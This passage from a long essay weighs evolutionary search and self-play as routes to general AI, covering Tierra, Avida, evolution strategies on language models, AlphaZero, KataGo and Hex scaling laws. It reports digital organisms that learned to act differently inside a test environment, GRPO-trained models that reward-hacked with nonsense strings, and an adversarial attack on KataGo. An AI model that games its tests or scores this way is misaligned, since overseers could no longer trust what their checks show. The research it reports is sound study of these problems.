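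There is some evidence that engineers can get far more out of each FLOP than evolution did. AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that plays the video game StarCraft II, took about $10^{23}$ FLOP to train, which Cotra notes is less than one second of evolution's computation. If its training had been only as efficient as evolution, it should have produced something like the earliest jellyfish. But AlphaStar's efficiency came from learning algorithms that people wrote, so it supports the version of the existence proof that relies on engineers and gives little support to the version that relies on the loop.

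Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, rejects biological estimates altogether, in a dispute with Cotra that Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reviews. He argues that biology and engineering use resources so differently that the amount one needed is almost no guide to the amount the other will need. It would be silly, for example, to predict that human-level AI would arrive in the year computers could first draw 20 watts, the power the brain uses. This is a strong objection to using the evolution estimate to predict a date. It is a weaker objection to using the estimate as an upper limit, which only requires that a good enough copy of evolution would work, though a limit this high isn't very informative.

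### Kokotajlo's smaller evolution

The simulated evolution in Kokotajlo's essay has 100,000 brains in each of 100,000 generations and uses a millionth of the compute in Cotra's total. This allows each brain about $3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP per second for its simulated year. That is 300 times Cotra's central estimate for a human brain, so some of it could be used to simulate the virtual world.

Kokotajlo's search uses less compute than repeating natural evolution would because it tries far fewer creatures, though it uses much more compute on each one. The whole run has $10^{10}$ lives, whereas one rough estimate that Shulman and Bostrom cite puts the number of creatures that have ever lived on Earth between $10^{30}$ and $10^{40}$, which is at least $10^{20}$ times more. The search could only work if most of nature's trials were unnecessary, or if the brains started from a design good enough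 to make up for the missing trials.

Calendar time is also a problem. To fit 100,000 generations into the five years of Kokotajlo's forecast, each simulated year would have to take about 26 minutes. Simulating one brain at that speed would take about six million H100s working together at their peak rate, and the delays in passing signals between them could easily make that speed impossible. His scenario assumes a trillionfold increase in compute, but that doesn't necessarily make a single brain run 20,000 times faster than real time.

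### Writing the learning algorithm instead

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes doubts that engineers would choose to repeat evolution even if they could afford it. He expects them to keep writing learning algorithms by hand rather than leave most of the design to a search whose results they don't understand. The Wright brothers similarly borrowed ideas from soaring birds but designed their aircraft themselves.

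Byrnes's main reason is that automated search suits programs that take little compute to run and are too complicated for people to write. An image classifier, for example, can label thousands of pictures a second and has to capture many details of how things look. Learning algorithms, by contrast, rest on a few simple principles, and testing one can take weeks on a supercomputer. If each test takes months, a search can run only a few dozen of them, which is enough to tune some settings but not to invent a new kind of learner. Byrnes also expects an evolved black box to run more slowly than a designed program, because programmers can't optimize code for a chip if they don't know what the code is doing. One commenter disagreed, estimating the slowdown at well under tenfold.

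Another commenter accused Byrnes of ignoring research on automated search over algorithms, including AutoML-Zero and a 2021 project by Co-Reyes and colleagues. The 2021 search arrived at temporal-difference learning, a standard method in which a system uses its later predictions to correct its earlier ones. The commenter saw this as evolution inventing the kind of algorithm Byrnes thought it wouldn't.

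Byrnes replied that the search had filled one gap in a program and people had written the rest. By his calculation, the search supplied at most 104 bits of information, compared with what was probably thousands of lines of human code. The researchers had also made sure that the search space included methods they already knew to be good. His reply is convincing about that project, because finding a known method in a space built to contain it is much easier than inventing it, but it doesn't show that larger searches would fail.

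How much a search can contribute depends partly on how many candidates it can evaluate. Picking the best of 100,000 brains supplies at most about 17 bits of information, so Kokotajlo's 100,000 generations could supply up to 1.7 million bits if the scores were reliable and the brains could run fast enough. That is 16,000 times what Byrnes credits to the 2021 search. One of Byrnes's commenters concluded from slow progress in getting systems to learn how to learn that a fully automated approach might take $10^{33}$ operations instead of $10^{28}$, but not that it would never work. Byrnes acknowledged that a few more searches of this kind might be all that is missing, though he doubted it.

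## Evolving programs and neural networks from scratch

Researchers have run much smaller versions of natural evolution on computers since the early 1990s, though nobody has enough compute to repeat it in full. In the versions closest to nature, programs copy themselves.

### Digital organisms

The ecologist Thomas Ray built a world called Tierra, whose organisms are short computer programs. He wrote a single ancestor, 80 instructions long. In an endless loop, it reserves memory for a daughter, copies itself there and splits the daughter off (Ray, 1995). Random changes to the instructions create variation. According to the University of Delaware's Messenger, a "time slicer" divides computer time evenly among the programs, and a "reaper" deletes the oldest programs or the ones that make the most errors.

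Survival is the only score in Tierra, where programs leave descendants only if they copy themselves before the reaper deletes them. Ray reports that parasitism, immunity, sociality and cheating all emerged from a single ancestor program. The parasites had lost their own copying code and used their neighbours' instead. This is a very pure kind of self-scoring, because a program's success depends only on the machine and the other programs. But all of these behaviours are ways of getting copied, and a program gains nothing from solving any other problem.

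Avida, a later system, lets researchers reward other abilities. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used it to study how complex abilities evolve. The experiment started with a program of 50 instructions that could copy itself but do nothing else. Its descendants could run faster by performing any of nine logic functions on 32-bit strings. The only logic operation in the instruction set was NAND, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise, so a program had to build every other function out of NANDs.

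The hardest function was EQU, which gives a 1 wherever two strings have the same digit. It takes at least five NANDs. Performing it made a program run 32 times faster, while the easiest functions only doubled its speed. Lenski and colleagues varied which functions earned a reward:

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
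| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

So evolution needed rewards for some simpler functions, but no particular one was essential. The shortest program for EQU that the researchers could write has 19 instructions. Each position can hold any of 26 instructions, so a random string of that length has about one chance in $8 \times 10^{26}$ of being that exact program. Other programs also compute EQU, so the real odds are better, but a search that gets no reward until it finds one is still mostly random.

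The successful lineages took between 51 and 721 mutational steps to reach EQU, and not all of them were improvements. In one lineage, a mutation more than halved the organism's fitness, and the next mutation produced EQU. When Lenski and colleagues reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared. A loop that kept only improvements would have discarded this lineage just before it reached EQU.

Avida is good evidence that random variation and selection can build something complicated when the intermediate steps are useful. But people supplied those steps by choosing the nine functions and doubling the reward for each extra NAND a function needed. Evolving general intelligence this way requires a similar series of rewards, and nobody knows what those rewards should be.

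### Why the novelty runs out

Ray hoped that Tierra, a world without a fixed target, would keep producing new things. An encyclopedia-style entry from the Swiss university EPFL notes that novelty eventually ceases there, as it does in other digital evolution systems.

Nobody has established the cause, but it seems likely that these worlds run out of problems for programs to solve. Once an Avida program performs all nine functions, it can only do better by copying itself more efficiently. In Tierra, programs compete for memory and computer time, and there may be only a few good ways to get more of either. In nature, each new species can create opportunities for others, for instance as prey or as a host. A later Avida study, *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, fits this explanation, since it links greater complexity to organisms evolving in response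 to each other. The programming language probably isn't the cause, since instruction sets like Tierra's can in principle express any computation.

Digital organisms are also good at getting around tests. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment by Charles Ofria, who also worked on the EQU study. Ofria wanted to study how his organisms cope with high mutation rates, without letting them evolve to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, his system measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent.

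Copying speeds stayed constant for a while and then started to rise again. The test environment always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. Ofria then made the test inputs random, like those in the main environment. The organisms evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped them up, which gave them a chance of passing the test and copying quickly afterwards. He finally fixed the problem by tracking copying speeds along each lineage during the run.

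Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions, so the collection can't show how often score exploits occur. But they think the most common kind of surprise in digital evolution probably comes from a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for.

### Evolving the weights of a neural network

Most mutations to an Avida program are harmful or have no effect. A neural network is easier to evolve in one respect, because its weights are numbers, and a small change to them usually changes its behaviour only slightly. Evolution strategies take advantage of this by combining information from many mutations into one step.

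Let $\theta$ be the list of a network's weights and $F(\theta)$ its score, such as the points it wins in a game. In each generation, the algorithm makes many copies of the network and adds random noise $\sigma\varepsilon$ to each copy's weights. Every entry of $\varepsilon$ comes from a standard bell curve, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the mutations. The goal is to raise the population's average score,

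$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[F(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon)\right] = \int F(x)\,p_\theta(x)\,dx,$$

where $x = \theta + \sigma\varepsilon$ is a mutated network and $p_\theta(x)$ is a bell curve centred on $\theta$, proportional to $\exp(-\lVert x-\theta\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2)$.

To find which way to move $\theta$, differentiate the average with respect to it. Inside the integral, $\theta$ appears only in the bell curve, whose derivative is

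$$\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(x) = p_\theta(x)\,\frac{x-\theta}{\sigma^2} = p_\theta(x)\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}.$$

Putting this back into the integral gives

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[F(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon\right].$$

The formula multiplies each mutation by the score it earned and averages the results. The algorithm estimates this average from $n$ mutated copies and moves $\theta$ a small step in that direction. High-scoring mutations therefore have more influence on the next generation, and this weighting replaces keeping some candidates and discarding the rest. The formula doesn't use the derivative of $F$, so the score can come from a game, a simulator or anything else that returns a number.

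Suppose a network has one weight, $\theta = 2$, and its score is $F(\theta) = -\theta^2$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the mutations $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\varepsilon = -1$ give weights of 2.1 and 1.9, which score $-4.41$ and $-3.61$. Multiplying each score by its mutation and averaging gives $(-4.41 + 3.61)/2 = -0.4$, and dividing by $\sigma$ gives $-4$, the true slope at $\theta = 2$. Because the slope is negative, the algorithm reduces the weight towards zero, where the score is highest.

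With many weights, each mutation changes all of them at once, but the algorithm gets back only one score. It can't tell which changes helped. For small mutations, the score changes by about $\sigma\, g\cdot\varepsilon$, where $g$ is the true gradient, the list of slopes for all the weights. After subtracting the unmutated network's score, which leaves the average the same, each copy contributes $(g\cdot\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon$ to the estimate. The average of this is $g$, but individual contributions vary widely around it. If the score depends on $k$ independent directions, then with $n$ copies

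$$\frac{\text{expected squared noise}}{\text{squared gradient}} = \frac{k+1}{n}.$$

With 10,000 directions and 100 copies, the squared noise is about 100 times the squared gradient. Small steps let the noise average out over many generations, but the search then needs more generations.

Here $k$ can be much smaller than the number of weights, because noise in a direction that doesn't affect the score does no harm. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a simple model that receives every input twice, which doubles the number of weights without making the problem harder.

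Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, avoids this noise by working backwards through the network to calculate the slope for every weight. Salimans and colleagues estimate that skipping backpropagation saves about two thirds of the computation, so a run with it takes about as much computation as three runs without it. An evolution strategy might need thousands of runs to estimate the same slopes well. Backpropagation is thus a single human idea that gives a large compute-equivalent gain, but it works only when the score is a smooth function of the weights.

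Games and robot simulators usually don't provide such a function, so reinforcement learning has to estimate the gradient from trial and error too. Many of its methods randomise the agent's individual actions, and the noise in their estimates grows with the number of actions in an episode. Evolution strategies avoid this problem by randomising the weights once per episode, which makes them more attractive for long tasks with late rewards.

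### Ten minutes on 1,440 processor cores

Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI tested how much adding processors could speed up an evolution strategy. On one machine with 18 cores, training a simulated humanoid to walk took about 11 hours. On 80 such machines, with 1,440 cores in total, it took 10 minutes.

The larger run was fast because its machines had to communicate very little. Each machine had the random seeds that generated the others' mutations, so the machines only had to share their scores and could reconstruct the rest. The larger run took less calendar time but used slightly more compute, about 240 core-hours compared with 198 on the single machine.

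They also trained networks on 51 Atari video games, using 720 processors for about an hour per game. The evolution strategy did better on 23 games and worse on 28 than the published scores from A3C, a reinforcement-learning method that had trained for a day. It needed 3 to 10 times as much data to match A3C on most games, but its total computation was about the same because it skipped backpropagation and some other calculations.

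Salimans and colleagues also found evolution strategies brittle without some extra design work. On some games, the mutated networks chose the same action whatever was on the screen, so their scores gave the search little useful information. The researchers fixed this with virtual batch normalisation, which made the networks more sensitive to small changes in the image. Even so, each network learned only a single game, and on Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, the evolved network scored zero.

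### Evolving the design of a network

Evolution can also design a network's architecture, meaning the operations it uses and how they connect, while backpropagation trains the weights. Each candidate then takes much more compute to evaluate, because it has to be trained first.

*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) introduced AmoebaNet-A, the first evolved image classifier to beat hand-designed ones. The researchers changed a standard selection method to favour younger candidates. On the same hardware, their search got results faster than one based on reinforcement learning, especially in the early stages. At equal size, AmoebaNet-A was about as accurate as networks found by more complicated search methods. A larger version set a record of 83.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

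Random search samples network designs independently, so comparing a search method with it helps show how much the method contributes. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) tested a version of random search that stops training unpromising networks early. On one standard language benchmark and one standard image benchmark, it did at least as well as ENAS, a leading architecture-search method. A second version, in which candidates shared trained weights, set a new record for architecture search on the language benchmark.

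This suggests that much of the success of architecture search came from people restricting the options to sensible designs, among which even a random choice can be good. It doesn't show that selection added nothing to AmoebaNet-A, because ENAS isn't an evolutionary algorithm.

*AutoML-Zero* (2020) tried to remove more of this human help. Its search starts with empty programs, changes them at random and periodically selects the ones that perform best on simple learning tasks. In one experiment, the data came from "teacher" networks with random weights. Evolution discovered neural networks trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error.

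*AutoML-Zero* answers Byrnes better than the search for reinforcement-learning algorithms that he criticised, because it builds its algorithms from much more basic operations. Most programs in such a space are useless, so random search also compares less well with evolution there. People still chose the operations and tasks, and a later experiment added operations to reduce the bias towards known algorithms. When the researchers started the search from an existing algorithm instead, it added known techniques suited to the task, such as shrinking the learning steps over time. Rediscovering these ideas is impressive, but it doesn't show that the same loop can find ideas people are still missing.

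### Evolution strategies on language models

Until recently, researchers mostly applied evolution strategies to networks with at most a few million weights. Language models have billions, and the noise formula suggests that evolving them directly should be hopeless unless only a few directions matter.

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) found in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* that evolution strategies can work with a population of only 30. They fine-tuned, or further trained, language models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights that had already learned from large amounts of text. In this work evolution changes the language model's own weights, whereas in systems such as AlphaEvolve a language model writes the mutations.

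Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to reach a target number by combining given numbers. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as $100 \times (6+3) + 50$. They compared evolution with PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement-learning methods for language models, and gave every method the same number of training evaluations. These are some of the results, as percentages of puzzles solved:

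| Model | Before training | PPO | Better GRPO run | Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Evolution outperformed reinforcement learning on all seven models tested, even though the reinforcement-learning settings were tuned for each run and the evolution settings were the same throughout. The differences were large, but they come from one kind of arithmetic puzzle, so they are weak evidence about general capability.

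Qiu and colleagues also rewarded a model for giving short answers. Models trained with GRPO sometimes exploited the score by producing short strings of nonsense symbols, unless they were penalised for moving too far from the original model. Models trained with the evolution strategy didn't do this, even without a penalty. Their explanation is that the strategy maximises the average score of many networks with similar weights, so an exploit that works only for one precise set of weights adds little to the average. This is plausible, but they tested it on only one task, and Ofria's organisms show that evolution can produce exploits that survive mutation.

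Earlier work used populations of 10,000 or more on much smaller networks. Qiu and colleagues don't know why a population of 30 is enough for billions of weights, but they suggest that fine-tuning a language model may depend on relatively few directions in weight space. If so, evolution works here because the earlier training has already done most of the learning.

### Training a language model from scratch

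Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, tested evolution both without that advantage and on pretrained models. They first had to make large populations practical. Normally, each mutated copy needs its own random change to every weight, which graphics chips handle inefficiently. Their method, EGGROLL, builds each layer's mutation by multiplying two thin matrices, which in the simplest case are a column and a row of random numbers. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this takes 8,192 random numbers instead of almost 17 million.

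All the copies can then share most of the computation, which makes training about a hundred times faster for models with a billion weights when the population is large. Although each mutation has a simple structure, the average of many mutations can change the weights in any direction.

They trained a small recurrent network from scratch. It reads text one character at a time and carries a memory forward. It uses only 8-bit integers, which makes it awkward to train with backpropagation. They tried populations from 2 to 1,048,576, and the largest population reached a prediction error of 3.40 bits per byte of text. A Transformer, the usual architecture for language models, reached 3.58 when trained with backpropagation on the same amount of data per step.

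The evolved model used about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the Transformer to get this 5% improvement. The two models also differ in architecture, not just training method, and the Transformer used plain gradient descent rather than the more advanced optimisers developers normally use. Neither model performs well. For comparison, gzip, a compression program from 1992, needs about 2.9 bits per byte on a standard sample of Wikipedia, though that is different text.

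Still, the experiment shows that extra compute can partly make up for limited data. Every population size used the same number of text sequences per step, and the larger populations learned much more from them. A population of 2 did far worse than the large ones, whereas Qiu and colleagues needed a population of only 30 to fine-tune a model thousands of times larger than a typical Atari network. This fits the idea that training from scratch leaves many more directions to search than fine-tuning does.

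Sarkar and colleagues also proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, the expected update in evolution strategies approaches the ordinary gradient if the mutation size $\sigma$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{d}$ as the number of weights $d$ grows. In this regime, evolution uses a large population to estimate the gradient that backpropagation calculates directly. It is most useful where backpropagation is unavailable or takes too much memory.

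Their results on pretrained models were stronger. After 12 hours on 32 GPUs, a model with 14 billion weights improved from 7% to 33% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. It improved only from 11% to 13% on HMMT, another competition, so the size of the gain varied even within mathematics. In tests on Qwen models, EGGROLL performed about as well as GRPO, a less dramatic result than Qiu and colleagues got on Countdown.

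Work in 2026 has extended the method and made it more efficient. *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies* (2026) applies it to networks whose units send all-or-nothing pulses, which are hard to train with ordinary gradients. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculate that, under a simple model of the score, the simplified mutations add little noise, raising variance by only 0.098% for a layer 4,096 units wide. They also cut the number of evaluations per mutation from two to one. Given equal time, their version did significantly better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 tests on models with up to 14 billion weights, and significantly worse in none. All 14 tests started from already trained models.

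## Self-play in board games

An evolution strategy can train a network on anything that returns a score, but somebody still has to supply the task. In a two-player game, self-play always provides an opponent of about the right strength. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM used self-play and temporal-difference learning to train TD-Gammon, a neural network that estimated each side's chances of winning at backgammon. It played nearly as well as the best humans, although Tesauro gave the stronger versions some hand-designed features of the board.

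Chess and Go took much longer. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength at Go without learning from human games. AlphaZero, a more general version from the same year, did the same in chess and shogi (Japanese chess). These two systems are the strongest evidence that agents can learn from a score without human examples.

### How the loop works

AlphaZero uses one neural network, which starts with random weights. The training loop has four steps, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues explain in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017):

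1. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move, $\mathbf{p}$, and a prediction of the result, $v$.
2. A tree search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations, with 800 simulations per move. It returns new move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, based on how often it tried each move.
3. AlphaZero chooses moves for both sides from $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ until the game ends. The rules then determine the result, $z$, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
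4. Gradient descent adjusts the network's weights, $\theta$, to bring $\mathbf{p}$ closer to $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and $v$ closer to $z$.

The last step minimises

$$l = (z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the error in the predicted result. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those from the search, and the third discourages large weights.

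The search improves on the network because it can discover that an unpromising move works well. In each simulation, it follows the move with the highest value of

$$V + kP\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1+N},$$

where $V$ is the average predicted result after that move, $P$ is the network's probability for it, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $N_{\text{total}}$ is the number of tries for all the moves together. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, uses this formula with $k = 1.1$.

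Suppose there are two legal moves, A and B, and the network gives A a probability of 80% and B 20%. After 100 simulations, the search has tried A 80 times with an average value of 0.1, and B 20 times with an average value of 0.3. The formula gives 0.21 for A and 0.40 for B, so the search tries B next. If the averages stay the same, B will have about 680 of the 800 visits when the search ends. The network then learns to give B a probability closer to 85%, and the next search starts from that better guess.

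AlphaZero keeps a single network and improves it by gradient descent, so it isn't an evolutionary algorithm. AlphaGo Zero did use some selection, because a new version had to win 55% of its games against the best earlier version before it could generate the training games. AlphaZero dropped this test and still learned well, so self-play training can work without selecting among networks. AlphaZero's training does rely on tree search and gradient descent, both of which people devised.

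### Why the score is reliable

The rules of a board game are fixed, so winning means the same thing throughout training. They also give every finished game a clear result, so there is no trained judge for the agent to exploit.

A program that knows the rules of a game can also simulate it perfectly, whereas a simulation of physics is only approximate. Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero the rules, which its search needs to determine what position each move leads to. Self-play between language models usually lacks these advantages, since few questions have rules that settle the answer.

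AlphaZero also started with some built-in knowledge of each game, such as the typical number of legal moves and a network layout that matched the board's grid. It used no human games, opening books or hand-written rules for judging a position.

The score is reliable but contains little information. Wu points out that a whole game gives the network only one noisy win or loss to learn from. The result doesn't identify which of a hundred moves was the mistake. The search makes up for this by giving the network a target at each move, and simulating a game takes so little compute that the network can play millions of them.

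### Hours on the clock and years of computation

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. During that time, 5,000 of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, generated games while another 64 newer TPUs trained the network. The table shows the full training runs and the results of 100-game matches played afterwards. The TPU-years count only the 5,000 chips that generated games.

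| Game | Training time | TPU-years | Training games | Opponent | Wins, draws, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 5 | 44 million | Stockfish | 28, 72, 0 |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 7 | 24 million | Elmo | 90, 2, 8 |
| Go | 34 hours | 19 | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero | 60, 0, 40 |

The AlphaGo Zero version in this match had trained for three days. AlphaZero didn't play the version that DeepMind trained for far longer. Wu, citing a later DeepMind paper, says the company's main Go run, which lasted several days, used about 41 TPU-years.

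AlphaZero learned quickly in calendar time but needed a lot of experience. It played 44 million games of chess in training, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 12,000 years. Its compute was large for 2017 but is small by current standards. It used 41 TPU-years, which at a peak rate of 92 trillion operations per second is about $10^{23}$ operations, less than a thousandth of Grok 4's training compute. This comparison is rough because the TPU figure counts 8-bit integer operations.

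The finished program also searched much more selectively than its opponents did. It examined 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. The two ran on different hardware, so the match compared complete systems rather than just their methods. Still, the result adds to Sutton's account of chess, in which massive search beat human understanding. Twenty years later, a program that had learned which moves to consider beat one that searched almost 900 times as many positions per second.

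### The same strength for a fiftieth of the compute

We can't tell from AlphaZero alone how much of its success came from its method and how much from its 5,000 chips. KataGo, an open-source Go program by David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street, makes the two easier to separate. It learns from self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero, but with several improvements.

Wu compared KataGo with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero. ELF had trained on 2,000 Nvidia V100 chips for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. KataGo trained on about 27 of the same chips for 19 days, or 1.4 GPU-years, and won 239 of 400 games against ELF when both searched the same number of positions. KataGo therefore needed about 50 times less compute to play at least as well as ELF, though its training took a few days longer.

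To find out where the gain came from, Wu removed one improvement at a time in training runs of about two days and measured how much longer KataGo took to reach the same strength:

| Improvement | Speedup | Specific to Go? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting who will own each point, and the final score | 1.65 | Yes |
| Letting distant parts of the board influence each other in the network | 1.60 | No |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1.55 | Yes |
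| Searching deeply on some moves and quickly on the rest | 1.37 | No |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 | No |
| Forcing the search to try unlikely moves, then discounting the bad ones | 1.25 | No |

KataGo searches quickly on most moves, so it finishes more games and learns from more results with the same compute. It also predicts who will own each point, which helps trace a loss to its cause. If it misjudges one corner, the error shows up in that corner and not only in the final result.

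The speedups multiply to a factor of about 9, with 3.6 from the general ones and 2.6 from the Go-specific ones. Wu attributes the remaining factor of more than 5 partly to differences in engineering. He also suspects that the short tests underestimated the gains, because several improvements helped little at first and more later. If he is right, those improvements are scale-dependent, meaning that their compute-equivalent gain grows as more compute is used.

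KataGo is strong evidence that ideas can have a large effect at fixed compute. Most of its improvements would be easy to copy, though, and Wu revived some of them from earlier Go programs. Even with better methods, KataGo's developers kept adding compute. By 2022, they had used more than 15,000 GPU-days to train it, about 30 times as many as in the original run.

### What more compute buys

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) kept the method the same and varied the compute. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9, and a bigger board makes Hex harder without changing the rules.

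Jones measured strength in Elo points, a rating scale on which a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91%. For players between random and perfect play, ten times the training compute added about 500 points, regardless of board size. A player with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the time.

Perfect play needed seven times as much compute for each step up in board size. On the 9×9 board, an agent trained on one gaming graphics card could reach nearly perfect play in about three hours. If the trend continued to 19×19, the size of a Go board, training on the same card would take almost 100,000 years. This extrapolates far beyond Jones's data, but it shows how a small increase in difficulty can cancel out a large increase in compute.

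Results on small boards predicted those on larger ones well, unlike the unreliable small-scale tests of language models that Lourie, Hu and Cho examined. This would help a search that has to test ideas with little compute. Playing strength also showed no sudden jumps that might suggest a network had discovered a key insight. Jones notes that the two-thirds win rate matches a toy contest in which each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number wins, but treats the match as a possible coincidence. If Hex worked that way, extra compute would mostly provide more draws from a pool of strategies, much like independent sampling.

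A program can also use compute to search during a game instead of training beforehand. On the 9×9 board, a player with ten times the training compute could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search compute. Extra training can therefore reduce the total compute needed by a program that will play many games.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found a similar pattern in Connect Four and in Pentago, a game about making lines of five on a board with rotating quarters. If players $i$ and $j$ used training compute $C_i$ and $C_j$, then player $i$'s expected score is

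$$E_i = \frac{1}{1 + (C_j/C_i)^{\alpha}}.$$

In both games $\alpha$ was 0.55, so doubling the compute gives an expected score of only 59%, and ten times the compute adds 220 Elo points. Jones's Hex results correspond to an $\alpha$ of about 1.3. Neumann and Gros don't know whether the games or the network designs explain the difference. If $\alpha$ for Go fell in this range, KataGo's fiftyfold reduction in compute would be worth between 370 and 850 Elo points.

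The trend in Connect Four and Pentago held until the agents approached perfect play. The best network size also grew with compute. By the formula for this growth, DeepMind could have used networks up to 100 times larger for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero and got stronger players from the same training time. The formula comes from much simpler games and networks, so it may not apply to Go or chess.

In checkers and Oware, an African game of capturing seeds, the trend broke for a different reason. Agents got stronger as their networks grew, but beyond a certain size they got weaker, even though they were still far from perfect play. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) offers a possible explanation. Both games remove pieces until the board is nearly empty, so many different games end in the same few positions. In Oware, the larger networks learned these endings better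 but got worse at openings, which matter more because a search can easily solve a nearly empty board without the network's help.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete, since leaving the late positions out of training didn't fix the problem. Chess and Go games don't converge on a few endings, so they may not have this scaling problem. But all these games used the same self-play loop and scoring, yet extra network capacity helped in some and eventually hurt in others.

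### General algorithm, narrow players

*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, describes AlphaZero as the first program to show that a general approach could also be strong. This is true of the algorithm, since the same code and almost the same settings worked for three very different games.

Self-play produced narrow players. DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game from random weights, so nothing learned from chess helped with shogi. The chess network couldn't process a Go position, because its input format was built for an 8×8 board with six kinds of piece. Wu trained a single KataGo network to handle several rule sets and board sizes from 9×9 to 19×19, which is a small step towards generality.

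AlphaZero is evidence that agents can score themselves, but it provides little evidence that self-play produces general capabilities if it runs long enough. More training made each network better at its own game. For each new game, DeepMind had to supply the rules and train a new network from scratch.

### Losing to a bad player

Even within Go, KataGo's skill had surprising gaps. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat it. These adversaries played a frozen copy of KataGo, which couldn't learn from its losses, and they could check how its network would respond to any position.

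The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search and was trained with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo. A simple rule about when to pass stopped the attack completely.

The researchers then trained a second adversary against KataGo with that rule in place. It lures KataGo into building a large circular group of stones and then captures the whole group. KataGo usually predicts a win with over 99% confidence until shortly before the capture, sometimes until the move before. The attack also works against KataGo without the passing rule:

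| Positions KataGo searches per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. At 10 million positions, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, it still lost most of its games. The extra search helped, but it took a great deal of compute to avoid a mistake that a person wouldn't make.

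Training the adversary took 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Amateurs easily beat the adversary at Go. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the adversary's trick by studying its games and used it without a computer's help. He beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of their games, and also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other people have used the trick against several other leading Go programs.

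These results also show a problem with rating players on a single scale. KataGo beats professionals, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. Elo ratings are reliable only when such cycles don't matter much, so KataGo's rating didn't reveal the weakness.

KataGo lost these games because it had seen too few positions of this kind in training; the rules scored each game correctly. In self-play, the agents' own moves determine which positions come up, and a copy with the same weakness is unlikely to exploit it. An idealised form of self-play provably converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real training can stop far short of that.

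### Attempts at repair

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with the circular trap. By May 2023, KataGo could reliably beat the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the retrained KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. It used a slightly different version of the same trap.

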